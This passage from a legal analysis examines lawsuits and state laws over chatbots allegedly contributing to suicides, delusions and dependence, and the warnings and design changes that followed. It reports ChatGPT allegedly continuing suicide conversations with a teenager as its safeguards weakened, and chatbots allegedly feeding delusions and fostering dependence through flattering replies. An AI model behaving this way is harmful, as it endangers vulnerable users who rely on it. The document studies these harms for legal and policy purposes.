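Third, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by Futurism. According to Lawler (2025), *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's terms of use bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and bar anyone from bypassing its protections or using it for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer found it "unbelievable" that OpenAI would base any part of its defence on this.

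The defense is a conventional one. In California, a user's own fault can reduce the damages, even under strict liability, and unforeseeable misuse can defeat the claim. But it is hard for OpenAI to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable, because a company that prohibits using its product for self-harm has foreseen that somebody will. The age rule has a similar weakness if, as alleged, ChatGPT's memory contained Adam's age and OpenAI did nothing to check for his parents' consent. The terms also don't work as a warning, because a parent would not learn from a ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm that a homework assistant might become a child's confidant.

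### "Less reliable in long interactions"

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post called "Helping people when they need it most". The company said its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and could be "less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards.

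This is close to the warning that the Raines say was missing, and OpenAI wrote it in a few sentences. Parents could also have acted on it easily. A parent who reads that long conversations are riskier can limit their length and still let the child use ChatGPT for homework.

OpenAI did not say in the post when it learned of the problem. "We have learned over time" could mean before GPT-4o's launch, during Adam's use of it, or after his death. The Raines have other evidence that OpenAI could at least have known. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a perfect score on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but only 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. Nothing in the complaint suggests that OpenAI could not have run the second kind of test in 2024. OpenAI also ran ChatGPT on its own servers and kept updating it, so it could have added a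 warning at any time, unlike a manufacturer whose product has left the factory.

OpenAI may try to keep the post from the jury. California evidence law generally bars plaintiffs from using a precaution taken after an accident to prove negligence. But the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict liability. Also, the part of the post that describes what OpenAI had learned is an admission of fact rather than a precaution.

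The Raines' amended complaint also makes two allegations that are hard to reconcile. It blames OpenAI for concealing that its safeguards degrade over a long conversation, but then calls the degradation story "a distraction" from the deliberate removal of the refusal rule. Plaintiffs may plead alternative theories, and both could be partly true. But if OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep talking about suicide, it was working as intended rather than failing as its safeguards wore down. The allegation about degrading safeguards fits a warning claim better, while the one about the removed rule is mainly a complaint about design.

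### Twelve cases before one judge

In November 2025, seven other plaintiffs petitioned for a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that places similar lawsuits from several counties before one judge. Four were suing over the death of a relative and three over harm to themselves. Their lawyers argued that the cases involved the same product and expected defences, and that separate judges might rule inconsistently in a field with few appellate decisions.

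Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate the cases on 3 February 2026. The San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists twelve cases under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431: five from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco, and one each from San Diego and Alameda. Murphy left out a thirteenth case because the court had no information that the petitioners had given proper notice of it. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself.

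The Raines might object to coordination because theirs was the oldest of the twelve cases, and the order stayed all of them, including any further challenge to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over. Coordination lets OpenAI argue each legal question once, but a loss would affect every case at the same time.

By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability, but that question was still undecided. There was no sign by then of a ruling on a demurrer (the state-court equivalent of a motion to dismiss), Section 230 or free speech, or of a trial date or settlement in *Raine*.

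### Lyons and the shooting cases

The killing behind the First County Bank case also led to a federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, on behalf of the estate of the son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. The family alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions in the weeks before the deaths. OpenAI argued that the federal case should not proceed alongside the state one. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument on 13 April 2026. His ruling addressed which court should hear the dispute and when. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether OpenAI owed a warning or whether the chatbot caused any harm. Because the federal case can proceed alongside the state one, a federal judge may decide some of these questions before Schulman does.

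A federal court in Florida might also rule on a duty to warn. OpenAI has asked it to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The claim there concerns warning other people or the authorities about a dangerous user, whereas the Raines say OpenAI should have warned users about a dangerous product. In October 2026, a widow suing over the shooting argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

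### The suits of 2026

Several of the newer plaintiffs are adults who survived. In July, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) described a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four more private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October: *Gates*, *Works*, *Hill* and *Habib*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three, omitting *Gates*. The *Hill* and *Works* suits concern harm to mental health, and the *Habib* suit concerns a death.

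A survivor can testify about what they would have done if OpenAI had warned them, which is a large advantage on a warning claim. In a death case, that evidence has to come from relatives. But an adult user cannot rely on the argument that a parent would have stepped in, and someone with an existing diagnosis has to separate the chatbot's effect from the course of the illness. Mania can start without any chatbot, so medical experts are likely to matter a great deal.

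Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. In *Habib*, his father, Charbel Habib, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. He told reporters that the family had felt Mathias was "totally safe", and that Mathias would have stayed away from ChatGPT had he known it was risky. The first statement is relevant to the fourth element of the California instruction, whether ordinary consumers would have recognised the danger. The second is relevant to the seventh, whether a warning would have made a difference, though a defence lawyer would ask how a father can be sure what his son would have done.

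By the time Mathias died, OpenAI had said publicly that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and the *Raine* suit had been in the news for eight months. Habib should find it much easier than the Raines to prove that OpenAI knew of the risk. But OpenAI also has a better argument that it had disclosed the risk or that the public already knew of it. The strength of that argument against a family in Lebanon may depend on whether any of this information appeared in ChatGPT itself.

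### Suits by the states

State attorneys general have sued as well. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 14 October eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October complaints mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents. The states cite its age ratings of 12+ and 13+, guardrails that are easy to circumvent, and flattering, humanlike replies that build dependency. They also object to its collection of children's data. Much of this overlaps with *Raine*, but the states are suing over OpenAI's statements about safety as well as missing warnings. A state alleging deceptive marketing generally doesn't have to prove that a warning would have saved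 a particular person, so it avoids the hardest part of the families' case.

### The social media trials

The litigation over social media addiction is the nearest guide to how a California jury might react. In March 2026 a jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* presents this as a verdict on design. A finding of negligent design does not establish that a missing warning caused harm, so the verdict offers limited support for the Raines' warning counts. It is more encouraging for their negligence case as a whole. In October 2023, in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected the strict product liability claims against the platforms but let negligence claims proceed, and the plaintiff still won. If Schulman accepts that ChatGPT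 is a service, the Raines could lose both strict liability counts and go to trial on negligence.

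## The warnings and design changes, and whether they work

Both companies changed their products after the lawsuits began. A few changes were warnings, meaning text that discloses a risk, but most were design changes, which alter what the chatbot or app does. A pop-up with a crisis hotline number counts as a design change here because it refers a person to help without disclosing a danger in the product.

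### Character.AI's changes

Character Technologies announced its first changes on 23 October 2024, the week Garcia sued. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* lists a hotline pop-up, a notice after an hour on the app, closer filtering for minors, and more prominent disclaimers that the characters are not real people. The company did not mention the lawsuit in its blog post, but linked to the post from a message of condolence to Sewell's family. The pop-up rarely appeared when Futurism tested suicide-themed characters by stating suicidal intent outright.

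In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers, trained to avoid sensitive and suggestive replies. It was also replacing a disclaimer that "everything characters say is made up" with more detailed text, according to *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. The disclaimers addressed confusion about whether the characters were real, which is a different risk from dependence. People can become dependent on a character even when they know it is software. The disclaimers also appeared only inside the app, and the parents in both lawsuits said they had not known their children were using it, as Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) noted.

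On 25 March 2025 the company began offering parents a weekly email showing how long their child had spent on the app and with which characters, but not what anyone had said. The teenager had to switch the feature on and enter the parent's address (Axios, *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"*, 2025), so a teenager who was hiding the app would be unlikely to use it.

The biggest change came on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a daily limit of two hours in the meantime. It gave questions from regulators as a reason (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, called the ban a "good first step" but worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become dependent. She added that the features that foster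 dependence remained for adults. The ban depends on knowing who is under 18, and the campaign group ParentsTogether said the company checked ages on children's existing accounts but not on new adult ones.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI had started on some of this before the Raines sued. On 4 August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said that its goal was not to hold users' attention, though it also tracked whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly. On 26 August, the day of the lawsuit, it published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), where it admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It attributed the timing to "recent heartbreaking cases" but named none. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it said that the work was "already" under way and that it had begun building tools for families earlier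 in the year. Belanger (2025), in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*, treated the 26 August post as an apparent reply to the Raines. Both accounts could be true, since a lawsuit can speed up work already under way.

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. If the software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the conversation and alert the parents if they see signs of acute distress. These alerts respond to the Raines' allegation that hundreds of moderation flags on Adam's account led to no intervention. But the teenager has to accept the link and can later undo it, although the parent then gets a notice. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI also told parents that its guardrails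 are "not foolproof" and that someone can bypass them on purpose. That warning does not cover the risk OpenAI had described in August, that safeguards can weaken without anyone trying to defeat them.

OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT answers people in distress. In September it planned to send some of their conversations to a slower "reasoning" model that follows safety rules more consistently, and in October it retrained the default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that the new version met the company's standards in 97 per cent of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50 per cent for the August version. On suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77 to 91 per cent. Clinicians who compared answers on that subject found 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from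 the new version than from GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

These tests grade the chatbot's answers against OpenAI's own rules. They do not measure whether users are better off, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, a rise from 50 to 97 per cent in about two months suggests that a safer design was feasible.

OpenAI outlined age prediction in September 2025 and began rolling it out on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the hours when the account is active. If it estimates that the user is under 18, or is unsure, it restricts content such as romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. These limits need no action from a parent, unlike the alerts, which still require a linked account.

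On 13 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had first withdrawn the model in August 2025 but brought it back after some paying users said they preferred its "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI (2026) said it made the final withdrawal because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. It did not mention the lawsuits. It also kept the model available to outside developers, which a company recalling a dangerous product would be unlikely to do.

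OpenAI introduced a version of the alerts for adults on 7 May 2026. An adult can name someone for the company to notify if its reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The feature works only for people who set it up in advance.

### What the new laws require

California's SB 243, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, too late to apply to Sewell's or Adam's death. It covers AI systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so ChatGPT probably falls within it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) imposes these main duties:

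- The operator must say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled.
- It must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol.
- It must tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
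- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
- It must disclose to users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors".

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

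The suitability warning comes closest to what the families wanted, but it is vague. An operator can comply without mentioning dependence or long conversations, and the statute requires the operator to inform users but not their parents.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires a crisis protocol. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) also requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, telling users they are not communicating with a human. The notice goes to adults as well as minors. The state's attorney general enforces the law, according to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*.

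Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, while Oregon will require operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. Oregon's rule regulates the chatbot's design, so it does not rely on teenagers heeding a notice. Users can sue under both laws, and Oregon sets damages of $1,000 per violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

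### How a statutory duty changes a negligence claim

Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a statute can settle whether a reasonable company would have given a warning. In California, a court presumes that a company was careless if it broke a safety law, the violation caused the injury, the injury was of the kind the law was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to a group the law was meant to protect. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

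If the company in the invented case from the first section had left out the suitability notice, the mother would no longer need an expert to testify that careful companies give one. She would still have to prove that the notice would have changed what happened, which is hard if it would have appeared only on her daughter's phone. A missing crisis protocol might be easier to connect to a death, because such a protocol governs what the chatbot does during the emergency.

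Complying with SB 243 is not a complete defence, because its duties expressly add to those under other law. A company that gives every required notice can still face a claim that it should have warned about dependence. The company can cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and a jury may give that some weight.

### Whether later changes prove earlier fault

Under California's *Ault* rule on later precautions, the Raines could use OpenAI's parental alerts to support their strict liability claims, but not to prove negligence. Courts restrict this kind of evidence because companies might otherwise put off repairs. *Ault* will probably not help the Raines if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service.

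Federal courts are stricter, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also bars using later precautions to prove a defective design or the need for a warning. That matters in *Lyons*, the federal suit over the murder-suicide. But both systems allow the evidence for other purposes. For example, if OpenAI testified that it could not have built a parental alert system in April 2025, the plaintiffs could reply that it launched one five months later.

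The rule also covers only precautions taken after the injury. OpenAI introduced parental alerts after Adam Raine died but before Mathias Habib did, so the rule would not exclude evidence of them in *Habib*. Habib's lawyers could cite the alerts as evidence that OpenAI already understood the danger, and OpenAI could cite them as evidence that it had taken care.

### What the studies show about dependence

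The most relevant experiment is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use.

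People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, against 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. But the researchers did not randomise how long people used ChatGPT, so heavy use may have caused dependence or resulted from it. The study also had no comparison group of people who did not use a chatbot.

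The results of the randomised part of the study are unhelpful to the plaintiffs because they weaken the simple argument that a more humanlike chatbot is more dangerous. With time spent held constant, people who had the expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed, by 0.11 on the five-point scale. People who discussed personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. However, the advantages of voice faded with heavier use, and neither voice was a romantic character.

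These participants also differed greatly from the teenagers in the lawsuits. The participants' average age was about 40, and most had never used a companion chatbot. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, while the Raines allege that Adam's use reached nearly four hours a day.

Other studies have mixed results. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were relevant factors. The experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) support the title's claim, but one measured loneliness just before and after a 15-minute conversation. A chatbot could relieve loneliness briefly and still increase dependence over several months.

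In an October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) put the number of users at over 700 million. If that many people used ChatGPT each week, 0.15 per cent would be about a million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that the figures might change substantially. The estimates don't show how many of these people were suicidal before they opened ChatGPT.

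### Whether warnings help

Reminders are meant to interrupt attachment as it forms. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told Gothamist that users know they are talking to AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts that process. This is plausible, but if users already know that the chatbot is not human, the reminder gives them no new information.

In an opinion paper of February 2026, Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University and Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee argued that mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human may be ineffective and may worsen distress in people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Someone who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness may feel lonelier when reminded that it is not a person. The researchers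 thought reminders might be less harmful in less emotional conversations. They did not test these claims in an experiment, and they called for research on how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them, as MSUToday (2026) reports.

Even if they are right, their objection applies only to reminders that the chatbot is software. The families mostly wanted warnings, addressed partly to parents, that a chatbot can foster dependence and that its safeguards can fail. A parent can act on that information without the child feeling rebuffed mid-conversation. Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher, told Axios in 2025 that stories about suicide lead parents to think "that's not my kid", but that seeing high usage might help them if they knew it was linked to poorer well-being. A weekly usage report with a sentence about dependence would test the families' theory more fairly than such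 a reminder.

### A knowable risk and a single death

The research bears most directly on what a company knew or could have known when the harm occurred. Fang and colleagues published in March 2025, more than a year after Sewell died but a few weeks before Adam did. Four of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, so the company can hardly deny knowing by then that heavy use and dependence were correlated. A court might still find that a correlation among adults did not establish a substantial danger to teenagers. The October 2025 estimates make that defence harder for later injuries, because by then OpenAI had itself included emotional reliance among the risks to test for before releasing a model.

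None of these figures can show why one person died. Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused this plaintiff's harm. The MIT and OpenAI study did not measure suicide, and even a study that found a higher suicide rate among heavy users could not identify which deaths would have happened anyway. To decide whether a chatbot caused a particular death, a jury would need evidence about the individual, such as the full chat logs, medical records from before and after the chatbot use began, and testimony from people who knew the person.
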